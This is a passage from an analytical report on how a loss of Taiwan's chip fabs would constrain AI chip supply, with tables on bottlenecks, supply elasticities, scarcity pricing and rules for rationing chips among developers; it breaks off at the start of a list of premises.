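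Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It inferred the number of chips from company revenues, converted that into wafers and memory using each chip's specifications, and divided by estimates of total supply. The world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers over the relevant period, so the four designers used roughly 400,000. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

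The effect of a loss therefore depends on which production step it hits and on whether AI designers can take capacity from other users. The table below assumes that the loss hits one step at a time and that AI chips previously used 12% of logic capacity and 90% of packaging and memory capacity. AI chip output before the loss is set to 100.

| Capacity lost | Output if AI keeps its old share of the step | Output if AI gets everything that survives |
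|---|---|---|
| 62% of advanced logic | 38 | 100 |
| 92% of advanced logic | 8 | 67 |
| 62% of advanced packaging | 38 | 42 |
| 90% of advanced packaging | 10 | 11 |
| 50% of high-bandwidth memory | 50 | 56 |

Bloomberg puts Taiwan's share of advanced logic at 62%. The 92% figure comes from older research that defines leading-edge chips more narrowly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few suppliers control each layer of the AI industry, quotes the 92% figure and puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at 90%.

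AI chips can draw on a large reserve of logic wafers now used for other products. If 62% of logic wafer supply were lost, AI designers could still make as many chips as before by taking about a third of the surviving wafers. Packaging and memory have almost no such reserve, because AI chips already use nearly all of both. The earlier calculation that cut Dean's 2026 output by 62% assumed AI would keep its old share of logic. That overstates the cut if packaging is spared, but understates it if the packaging plants are lost too, since packaging is more concentrated in Taiwan than logic is.

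AI designers could probably outbid other customers for wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because designers could outbid phone and PC makers without waiting for new factories. However, the capacity they could take from other customers is shrinking. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phones also need, and Epoch expects AI to take a growing share of advanced logic. If that share reached 40%, a 62% loss of advanced logic capacity would reduce AI output even if every other customer got nothing.

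The scarcest step has also changed. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added lines, the four designers' share of packaging fell to 80 to 85%, and memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025 the designers were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. A forecaster modeling a fab loss in 2027 therefore can't assume that the 2025 proportions still hold.

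### The plants that would survive

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the surviving advanced logic capacity would belong mainly to TSMC's plant in Arizona, Samsung and Intel.

TSMC announced the Arizona plant in 2020 with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. The plant now makes chips on a 4-nanometre process, the same family that Nvidia uses for its Hopper and Blackwell chips. At the announced size, it would make 240,000 wafers a year. If all of them were used for AI chips, that would be about 60% of what the four designers used in 2025. But *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, points out that the chips go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so they would need a packaging plant outside Taiwan.

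Samsung makes 3- and 2-nanometre chips in South Korea and has been building a plant in Texas. It also makes high-bandwidth memory and does its own advanced packaging, so it is the only one of the three companies that could supply every step. Intel began volume production on 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona in late 2025, mostly for its own processors. It also has its own packaging technology.

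Engineers design a chip for one company's process, so a design made for TSMC won't produce working chips at Samsung or Intel. Stratechery says getting a chip working on a new process takes years, and gives this as a reason customers stay with TSMC even as it raises prices. TSMC's Arizona lines that already run Nvidia's designs could switch from other products to AI chips and deliver within about four months, if packaging is available. Most of what Samsung and Intel could add would come a year or more later.

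### New plants and the machines they need

Epoch AI has compiled the typical times between deciding to invest and getting the compute. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a large data centre takes one to two years. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for equipment, mostly from ASML. Building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and the time to reach full output.

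Other sources give shorter times for a new fab. *GATE* cites a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020 in which construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says two to three years. The studies use different start and end points, and Epoch admits that its definition is vague. In an emergency, a government could speed up permitting, and several projects could proceed at once.

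| Time since the loss | What can respond | Rough supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 months | Unfinished chips; old chips kept running | 0 for new chips |
| 4 to 12 months | Surviving lines that already make AI designs switch from other products | 0 if packaging is lost, perhaps 0.5 if only logic is |
| 1 to 3 years | New packaging lines, machines added to existing fabs, chips redesigned for other manufacturers | 0.3 to 1 |
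| 4 years or more | New fabs | Above 1, up to the limit on machines |

The elasticities are rough judgements from the lead times and not measurements.

Even over the longest horizon, chip supply is limited by the number of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by ASML. Europe 2031's forecast, which builds on work by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, assumes that there will be about 700 EUV machines by 2031. It estimates that if they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce chips that draw 780 to 870 gigawatts in total, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if half their capacity went to AI.

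The forecast is for 373 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. Annual growth slows from 3.4 times in the past to about 2.2 today and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV machines is limited. The forecast assumes no fab loss and still requires 43 to 48% of all EUV capacity.

A loss in 2026 that removed 62% of that capacity for the whole period would leave enough for about 300 to 330 gigawatts. Supply would then fall short of the forecast even if phone and PC makers got no more advanced chips. This is a worst case, since ASML would send new machines to the surviving fabs. But the 700 already includes those deliveries, and ASML would have to build extra machines to replace those in the lost fabs. A flat supply curve at a higher price may describe the market well five years after a loss, but only up to a quantity that depends on how fast ASML can expand.

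### How models encode the delay

*GATE* represents slow supply with an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding production quickly. *GATE* gives the total amount that investors must spend in a year as

I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(a × I_q × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

Here Q is the existing stock of compute, in FLOP per year. H is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar buys at ordinary prices. I_q is the value of the new compute that investors get, measured at ordinary prices, so I_q × H is the amount of new compute. The timescale *a*, two years by default, sets how fast the stock can grow before extra costs become large. The exponent χ, four by default, sets how steeply those costs rise.

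The formula is easier to use with *x* for new compute as a share of the existing stock, which is I_q × H ÷ Q. Dividing the total by I_q then gives the average price investors pay, compared with the ordinary one:

price multiple = [(1 + a*x*)^χ − 1] ÷ (χa*x*)

| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Price multiple with the default values |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.75 |
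| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

Suppose a group of companies wants to double the existing stock of compute, which would cost $100 billion at ordinary prices. Adding it all within a year costs $1 trillion. Spreading the additions evenly over four years costs about $200 billion in total, or somewhat less because later additions get cheaper as the stock grows.

The formula also implies a supply elasticity of (1 + a*x*) ÷ ((χ−1)a*x*), because the price of the last unit bought is (1 + a*x*)^(χ−1) times the ordinary price. With the default values, the elasticity is 2 when new compute is 10% of the stock, 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%, and it stays above one-third however high the price goes. *GATE* therefore never produces a hard cap, although it describes the supply of compute as probably "highly inelastic".

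The default values seem to make prices rise too steeply for recent years. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so new compute was at least 200% of the starting stock. At that level the formula gives a price 39 times the ordinary one, which nobody paid. Suppliers had seen the demand coming and started building lines a year or two earlier, which the formula leaves out. It might be more accurate after a sudden loss, when suppliers have made no such preparations.

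The formula also has no term for a fab loss, because the cost of expanding depends on the stock of installed compute, which survives, and not on the number of working fabs. A forecaster therefore has to represent the loss by changing a parameter. If 40% of capacity survives, a natural choice is to multiply *a* by 2.5, from two years to five, because a given amount of new compute then strains the industry as much as 2.5 times that amount did before. Five years is slightly above *GATE*'s suggested range of one to four.

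If new compute in a year would have been 100 units, equal to 50% of the stock, the same spending buys about 60 units after the change. Doubling the spending buys 78 units, a rise of 31%, compared with 100% under a price spike and none under a cap. This reasonably describes the second or third year after a loss. It overstates the response in the first year, because the formula always lets buyers pay to go faster, but ASML cannot deliver a machine next month at any price. Epoch AI similarly criticizes *GATE* for not explicitly including bottlenecks that take a fixed time.

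Epoch instead models the delay directly. It estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to lead times. Extrapolating the growth in OpenAI's compute puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for longer lead times moves it to around 2035. The estimate describes ordinary growth, but a forecaster could add a fab loss by lengthening the delay.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, the successor to Cotra's, has a different delay, the "hardware adoption delay" between a new chip design and its commercial release. Davidson's best guess is one year, an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. His low value is zero, for designs that existing production lines can print straight away, and his high value is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a new fab. After the release, manufacturers need months or years to make enough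 of the new chips to matter, and the model has no separate parameter for that.

The delay therefore postpones better chips but doesn't limit the number of chips. Davidson acknowledges this gap in a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report*, where he says that heavy demand for AI chips could push prices back up "somewhat". He had not analysed the size of the effect and expected it to depend on how quickly production could grow. A forecaster could represent a fab loss in his model by lengthening the delay, but that would change only the quality of new chips, so they would have to model the drop in quantity separately.

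### Higher production cost or scarcity rent

The price-spike model fits a rise in production cost, but judging by Nvidia's costs, most of a large price rise after a fab loss would probably be scarcity rent.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the financial year that ended in January 2025, so each dollar of sales cost it 25 cents to produce. At that margin, an H100 priced at $30,000 would cost $7,500 to produce. The margin covers all of Nvidia's products, and the H100 itself probably cost less. Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James estimated in 2023 that one cost about $3,320 to make.

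The logic die is a small part of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that logic stayed at 13 to 14% of what the four designers spent on components between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63% and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. These figures cover the cost of the chips, about $53 billion in 2025, but not networking, cooling or buildings.

Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. His main example is gallium, a metal that is refined almost entirely in China and accounts for a tiny part of a chip's cost. Even a large rise in gallium's price would barely change the cost of the chip, but a chipmaker that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. He concludes that the danger with such inputs is losing access to them, not paying more for them.

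Logic dies are a less extreme case of the same thing. If surviving fabs doubled their wafer prices, the cost of making an H100 would rise by about $1,000, or 3% of its price. If they charged ten times as much, the cost would rise by about $9,000, and an H100 would sell for about $39,000 if Nvidia passed on the whole increase. If Nvidia's profit per chip stayed the same, production costs would have to rise sevenfold, from $7,500 to $52,500, to push the price to $75,000, 2.5 times its old level. Higher wages in Arizona or wartime shipping costs could not raise production costs that much.

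Nvidia could charge far more than its costs before any fab loss, partly because customers had built their software around its chips, so the remaining $22,500 in the original price is not all scarcity rent either. A more realistic version of the 40-unit example would split the old price of 1 into 0.25 of cost and 0.75 of existing margin, then add the rent from the loss.

How long a forecaster should keep the price high depends on whether higher costs or scarcity rent raised it. Costs from moving production to more expensive places would last as long as production stayed there. Scarcity rent falls when supply recovers or buyers' budgets shrink. Nvidia's margin is thick enough that it could absorb a moderate rise in costs without raising its price.

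### Whether high prices bring more chips

Scarcity rent should attract investment, because it means an extra chip is worth much more than it costs to make. Events since 2022 suggest that this happens much faster at some production steps than at others.

Industry estimates used by Epoch AI imply that TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. They put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

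Investment in leading-edge logic did not respond quickly to demand for AI chips. Stratechery shows that TSMC's capital spending jumped in 2021, then stayed roughly flat, falling slightly in 2023 and 2024 while demand for AI chips took off after ChatGPT's release. It rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said the 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, with most of the new capacity arriving in 2028 and 2029.

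Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution is rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from building it, so TSMC still has to bear them if demand disappoints. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. If TSMC builds too little, its customers lose most of the revenue because they can't serve their own users. They can't easily switch to another foundry, so TSMC has little reason to take on more risk. Stratechery expects this to change only if Samsung or Intel becomes a real competitor.

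The argument may understate how much TSMC responds to price, since logic was not the scarcest step in 2024 and 2025. More fabs would not have produced more AI chips then without more packaging and memory, and AI chip designers could buy wafers that would otherwise have gone to other customers. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, now describes silicon from TSMC as the bottleneck, and the company is spending more.

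Memory makers have also been slow to catch up, and their customers have tried to share the risk. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. This suggests that wealthy buyers can overcome a supplier's caution about expanding, but the new lines would still take time to build.

After a fab loss, the incentive to build new fabs would depend on the cause. If an earthquake or a war destroyed the plants, Samsung and Intel would know the shortage would last for years, and they could expect to earn unusually high profits from new fabs. A blockade could end at any time, so a company that started a $20 billion fab during one might finish it just after Taiwan's plants had returned to full output. Supply would probably respond less to the same high price during a blockade, unless governments guaranteed to buy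 the chips.

The rent also has to reach the companies that can expand. If Nvidia keeps it, TSMC's rivals and the memory makers get little more than their old prices and have little extra reason to build. Prepayments and higher wafer prices would pass it on to them.

### German gas in 2022

The bottleneck rule assumes that nobody can replace a missing input with anything else. Economists argued over the same assumption in 2022, when Germany had to decide whether it could manage without Russian gas, which made up more than half of its gas imports.

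In March 2022 Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues published *What if?*, which estimated the effect on Germany of an immediate stop to Russian energy imports. They assumed that Germany could replace part of the gas and would be about 30% short. If industry could not substitute at all, production that depended on gas would also fall by 30%, and so would everything that depended on that production. But they argued that even a small ability to substitute greatly reduces the damage, and that firms can substitute more than their engineers expect. They estimated a loss of 0.5 to 3% of GDP. Industry leaders predicted far worse, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models.

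Russia cut gas deliveries in stages over the summer and stopped the Nord Stream 1 pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (2023), by Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, reports that Germany used about a fifth less gas than usual between the summer and the following spring, and that industry cut its use by about a quarter. Output in energy-intensive industries fell sharply, but industrial production as a whole held up much better, and the economy shrank only slightly over the winter. Some firms switched to other fuels, and others imported gas-intensive products such as ammonia instead of making them.

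The warnings of collapse in Germany were wrong, which is a reason to doubt any forecast in which a 60% loss of one input automatically means a 60% loss of everything made with it. But Germany's loss was easier to absorb than the loss of Taiwan's plants would be. Germany had months to fill its storage and bought more gas from Norway and by ship. Its firms could also import ammonia from countries that still had cheap gas. If Taiwan's plants stopped, the whole world would lose their output at once and could not import chips from anywhere else.

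An AI chip can't do without its memory or packaging, so most of the substitution would have to come from users of chips. Developers could run smaller models, keep old chips in service or use chips made on older processes, which need more electricity for the same work. If memory were the scarce part, designers could also put less of it on each chip, which would reduce performance somewhat. All of these changes would help more in the second year than in the first, as German industry also took months to adapt.

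## Rationing: who gets chips when price does not decide

A quantity cap fixes how many chips the industry makes in a year, but it doesn't determine who receives them. If sellers let the price rise to the market-clearing level, the chips go to whoever will pay most. The largest sellers of AI chips often keep their prices below that level and allocate the chips in other ways, which economists call rationing. Buyers already faced rationing by 2026, when demand for AI chips far exceeded supply without any fab loss.

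### Why sellers hold prices down

In April 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, why the company doesn't sell scarce chips to the highest bidder. Huang said that Nvidia never does this and called it "a bad business practice". He said Nvidia keeps to its quoted price even if demand soars because he wants customers to be able to rely on the company. He acknowledged that other chip companies raise their prices when demand is high.

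Holding prices steady during a shortage makes commercial sense for a company that expects repeat business. A cloud company planning data centres several years ahead has to commit to a supplier before it knows what chips will cost. If it expected Nvidia to raise prices in every shortage, it would have more reason to design its own chips, as Google and Amazon do. Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, so it makes a large profit at the listed price and gives up only the extra it could charge during a shortage.

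Sellers also worry about customers who get nothing. Fortune (2024) described buyers who saw each chip as an advantage for themselves and a loss for their rivals, and said Huang had to divide Nvidia's supply without damaging relationships. Earlier that year, Robison (2024) reported that he had assured investors that Nvidia tries to "allocate fairly".

Nvidia may also want to depend less on a few giant customers. Patel suggested that it steers chips towards small cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda for this reason. Huang denied this, although he also said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Huang's account of how Nvidia allocates chips "disingenuous". Outsiders can't settle the question, because Nvidia doesn't publish its order book.

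Long contracts also slow price changes. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most rentals run for at least six months and the largest for four or five years. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) The cloud companies use these contracts to borrow money, so they also want fixed prices. If every contract lasted four years and a quarter of them expired each year, a rise in the price of new contracts to 2.5 times its old level would raise the average price by only a little over a third after a year.

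Fear of regulators is another plausible reason, since a company that multiplied its prices during a war could expect an investigation. But there is little evidence for it, and Huang gave reputation as the reason.

Memory makers, by contrast, have let prices rise. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common types of memory, were on track to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised AI server prices by more than the increase in the cost of parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects as a result. So a forecaster can't assume that the whole industry would respond to a shortage in the same way. After a fab loss, memory might go to the highest bidder while TSMC and Nvidia rationed logic and finished chips.

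### Demand that TSMC could not meet

TSMC normally divides its capacity according to forecasts that customers give it each year. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, published early in 2026, cites a report by the news site The Information that TSMC had turned down requests for more output from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips. Maruccia also wrote that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told investors that the company's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand.

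Wei repeated the message after the annual shareholder meeting in June. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" and reports his comment that shortages had spread across the whole supply chain. He also promised shareholders stable prices, according to *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand* (Morales, 2026). The promise was less firm in the Reuters version, relayed in Croatian by Bug.hr's *TSMC ne uspijeva pratiti potražnju za AI čipovima*. There, Wei said he would like to charge more but planned no sudden increases like those memory buyers had faced. In both versions, he was telling shareholders that the company would not use price to bring demand down to supply.

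The shortage continued through the autumn. On its earnings call of 15 October, TSMC said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Because orders can exaggerate demand, the company had also looked at its customers' finances, data-centre construction and access to electricity, and had sent a team to inspect sites in the United States. It found that demand still exceeded supply. On 23 November, TSMC said in a statement that its advanced capacity was still short (printed in full in NOWnews, 2026, *AI市場雜音不斷！台積電信心喊話*). The company had an interest in sounding confident because investors were selling chip shares, but its message had not changed since the start of the year.

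### Rents rose, then capacity ran out

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 cloud companies and renters every month. Its index of one-year rental contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. The longer price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also covers on-demand rental, where customers pay by the hour without a contract:

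| Month | One-year contract ($ per hour) | On-demand ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | sold out |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out |

The ranges cover the middle half of the prices that SemiAnalysis collected. On-demand prices stayed the same from October to January, even as chips became scarce, and then there were none left to rent. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their on-demand prices only occasionally, so the share of their chips in use is a better sign of demand.

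Contract rents rose, but not by enough to clear the market. By March, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent an H100 for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour per chip for interruptible use of Nvidia's newer B200 on Amazon's cloud, while SemiAnalysis's composite index, an average across providers, has put the same chip at $3.68. The gap gives a rough idea of the shadow price, although it reflects only a few desperate buyers in one part of the market.

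Renters caused some of the shortage by refusing to give up on-demand chips, presumably because they doubted they could get them back. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells market data to investors, so it benefits when people take the shortage seriously.

The firm's public table stops in April, and later figures come from other measures:

- In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported data from the pricing company Ornn, by way of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.
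- In the middle of that month, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual H100 transactions, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53.
- On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 and H200 rents had risen over the week. It put the B200 at $9.52, which is an "implied" price that readers shouldn't compare with the others.

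EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and these numbers can't be combined into a single series, but they suggest that H100 rents were higher in the autumn than in the spring. S&P Global Energy launched its own daily price assessments late in 2026, saying that the cost of computing capacity is hard to compare because providers and contracts differ.

### Higher prices and cash in advance

By autumn there were signs that TSMC would raise its own prices after all. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report from the market research firm TrendForce that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for advanced packaging and 5 to 10% more for advanced wafers in 2027. Customers who wanted more than their original allocation might also pay a premium, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%. TSMC had not confirmed any of this. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb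 up to 20% next year* (2026) gave a higher figure for wafers and reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of increases for the first quarter.

Even if all of it is true, increases of this size would hardly affect demand for AI chips. If packaging became 20% more expensive and wafers 25%, an H100 would cost only about $480 more to make, based on Epoch AI's component shares, while Nvidia sells it for about $30,000. The premium on extra orders matters more, because each customer would get a basic share at the ordinary price and have to bid a little extra for anything beyond it. TSMC would still set the basic shares.

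TSMC may also have begun to ration by credit. Eastmoney's *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026), a Chinese news item dated 16 November, describes a credit limit for each customer, reportedly based on the customer's balance sheet, competitiveness and outlook, and on historical loss rates. Customers must pay cash for orders above the limit, and some must pay in advance to keep their reserved capacity.

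The Eastmoney item credits the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, which cited unnamed industry insiders. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, traces the story to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, between 18 and 20 November. Since the Eastmoney item is older, the Commercial Times is the more likely origin. Faisal adds that TSMC has neither confirmed the reports nor announced a new policy, so the reports of credit limits rest on anonymous sources. If the limits exist, Faisal expects them to burden designers of custom AI chips most, several of which fund themselves with convertible bonds.

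A customer who can't pay early could lose its place to one who can, although both would pay the same price per wafer.

### Queues, deposits and old customers

Huang said that Nvidia fills purchase orders in the order they arrive, except that it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready, to keep its own output moving. Under this rule, a developer with an early order and a finished data centre gets its chips before a richer one that ordered later.

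Renting works less like a queue. Before late 2025, cloud companies competed for customers and cut prices to keep their chips busy. By early 2026 they could pick their clients, choose start and end dates, and demand more money up front. SemiAnalysis assumes a 25% prepayment in its price table for contracts of three months or longer. Smaller AI developers mostly rent for one to three years, but they were increasingly seeking contracts of over four years and even agreeing to prepay more than 20%, terms that had been unusual.

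Existing customers had a further advantage because they could renew their contracts. AI developers were extending old H100 contracts, sometimes until 2028 and at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so those chips did not return to the market. After a fab loss, few new chips would arrive, so such renewals would matter even more, and a developer that did not already have many chips would find little to rent.

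Scientists who rent from the big clouds have met similar obstacles. Sochat and Milroy (2025), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, report in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* that customers often have to apply by hand for a quota, a limit on how many machines they may request, and that even an approved quota doesn't guarantee that the machines are available. In one of their tests, the cloud provider charged $4,000 while they waited for machines that never arrived. Providers don't explain how they allocate capacity, but Sochat and Milroy infer that they probably rank customers by reputation and spending.

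Amazon once auctioned its spare computing capacity. It dropped the auctions in 2017 and has since set prices with an algorithm that customers can't see. Sochat and Milroy suspect Amazon did this to raise its profits, and they cite a finding that prices mostly went up afterwards. Amazon's choice is a further reason to doubt that sellers would turn to open bidding after a fab loss.

### What governments can order

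A government can override all of these arrangements. In the United States the main tool is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and has renewed many times since. It lets the president require companies to accept orders that serve national defence and to fill them before any others. The act defines national defence to include emergency preparedness, so the government could use it for ventilators and vaccines during the Covid pandemic.

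The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods, including chips. A government agency or its contractor attaches a rating to an order, either DO or the more urgent DX. With few exceptions, the supplier must accept the order and delay unrated work if necessary to deliver on time. It must also rate its own orders for parts and materials, so the priority passes down the supply chain. It can't charge more for a rated order than for a similar unrated one, and the act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays.

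Priority ratings only move particular orders to the front of the queue. The Defense Production Act also lets the government allocate materials. The Commerce Department can tell a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet, cap the amount of a material that may go to a given use, or direct the company to take or stop a specific action. Before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. The act doesn't authorise price controls, so the government could change who gets chips while the listed price stayed the same.

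In 2020, the government used the act to order Catalent, a contract manufacturer, to make room for Covid vaccines. Another Catalent customer, Horizon Therapeutics, lost its slots for filling vials of Tepezza, its eye disease drug, and its patients faced a shortage. TSMC is in a similar position to Catalent because it also makes other companies' products on shared lines.

The act applies only to companies operating in the United States. After a loss in Taiwan, the president could claim the output of TSMC's Arizona plant, Intel's American fabs and, once it is running, Samsung's Texas plant. He could also direct Nvidia's deliveries. But SK Hynix makes its high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, outside the act's reach, so the United States could control all the advanced wafers made on its soil and still lack the memory to turn them into AI chips. The South Korean government would then have a say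 in who got the chips.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 includes a narrower version of this power. During a declared supply crisis, the European Commission can require certain chip plants, mainly those that benefited from the act, to put orders for critical sectors first. Europe makes few of the chips that AI developers need, so the power would matter less to them.

Governments already use export controls to decide who may buy advanced chips. Reuters reported in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, published by The Straits Times, that new American rules took effect on 19 November 2026. The rules led TSMC to halt some Chinese orders for chips made on 16-nanometre and more advanced processes unless the customer has an American export licence. Previously, TSMC could check for itself whether a design fell below the American limits. The details come from two unnamed people, but TSMC confirmed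 that it would comply. The US can restrict a Taiwanese factory's sales this way, so its power over chip supply extends further through export law than through the Defense Production Act.

If no government steps in, contract law supplies a weak default. Under the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales, which nearly every American state has adopted, a seller that loses part of its capacity to an event neither side planned for must divide the remainder among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. The seller may include regular customers who have no current contract. Proportional cuts would probably pass this test, but other methods might too, and companies can write their own terms. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract, only a relationship of almost thirty years. If so, no written agreement determines what Nvidia would get from TSMC's surviving plants.

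### Dividing forty units

In the running example, a fab loss cuts the supply of new compute from 100 units a year to 40. Suppose sellers keep the old price, buyers still request 100 units in total, and one developer wants 10 of them. If a unit is 250,000 H100-equivalents, it is asking for 2.5 million. What it gets depends on the rule:

| Allocation rule | Units the developer gets in the first year |
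|---|---|
| Every buyer takes the same proportional cut | 4 |
| Sellers give up the fixed price and sell to the highest bidder | up to 10 |
| The government reserves 20 units and sellers share the rest proportionally | 2 |
| Sellers honour existing contracts, plant by plant | 10 or 0 |
| Sellers fill orders by date | anything from 0 to 10 |

With proportional cuts, every buyer gets 40% of what it asked for. If the government first reserves 20 units, the other 20 have to cover the same 100 units of requests, so each buyer gets 20%. If the government's 20 had been part of the original 100, the developer would get 2.5 units instead of 2. It could get many more if it worked for the government and received some of the reserved chips.

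Following existing contracts produces the most uneven result. A developer whose chips came from a plant in Arizona would keep all 10 units, while one whose chips came from a destroyed plant in Taiwan would get none. If every plant had served similar customers, the average would still be 4 units, but no developer would receive that amount. Nvidia could prevent this by pooling the chips from all its plants before distributing them, which would turn the contract rule back into proportional cuts.

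A queue turns the shortage into a delay. The surviving plants need two and a half years to fill 100 units of orders at 40 a year. If 60 units are ahead of the developer's order, the developer waits 18 months for its first chips and another three months for its last. If its order falls within the first 40 units, it gets all its chips in the first year and the loss barely affects it.

Export controls would leave fewer buyers to share the supply. If the controls shut out buyers who had requested 15 of the 100 units, the remaining buyers would split the 40 available units in proportion to their 85 units of requests, and the developer's share would rise from 4 units to 4.7.

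The cap and total demand are the same in all of these cases, yet the developer gets anywhere from none of its order to all of it. A forecaster therefore needs an allocation rule as well as a quantity cap to determine any one developer's compute.

The price-spike model implicitly cuts every developer's chip purchases by the same proportion, because it divides each budget by the same higher price, although forecasters rarely state this rule. If a developer budgeted 10 for 10 units and the price rises from 1 to 2.5, it can afford 4 units, the same number it would get under proportional cuts. The two models then give the same result for each developer as well as for the total, but only if no developer raises its budget to outbid the others and no seller or government favours anyone.

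Proportional cuts also encourage buyers to exaggerate. If the developer asks for 30 units instead of 10 and the others ask honestly for 90, total requests rise to 120, everyone gets a third, and the developer receives the 10 it wanted. If all the buyers triple their requests, each gets the same number of chips as if all had asked honestly, but the order book contains 300 units when real demand is only 100. TSMC therefore has good reason to inspect data centres and, if the reports are right, to ask for cash. Forecasters also have reason to distrust order books after a loss.

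Resale would undo part of any allocation. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters and sublet the pieces. A company that received 10 units under an old contract but valued them less than a rival did could rent them out at the higher rate and keep the scarcity rent. Chips would then move towards the highest bidder even though the original seller never raised its price. But developers competing for the same customers would be reluctant to rent chips to each other. The Defense Production Act also lets the government prohibit buying up designated scarce materials to resell above the market price.

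In the first months after a loss, contracts and the order queue would probably decide most deliveries, because they are already in place. Governments would need time to choose their priorities, but they would be more likely to impose them the larger the loss and the closer it came to a war. A forecaster who doesn't know which rule would apply could give equal weight to proportional cuts, open bidding, a government reserve and plant-by-plant contracts. If the developer wins its full 10 units in the bidding and has a 40% chance of holding a contract with a surviving plant, its expected share is 5 units, though it could get anything from nothing to its whole order.

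## Whether a high bid can still buy a frontier-scale training run

Someone forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability usually cares more about the largest training run than about the world's total compute. A cap on the world's chips might therefore matter little if one rich developer could still buy enough for a frontier-scale training run, meaning one about as large as the largest under way or planned at the time.

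The argument that money would still be enough has four premises:

1. One run needs only a minority of the chips that remain.
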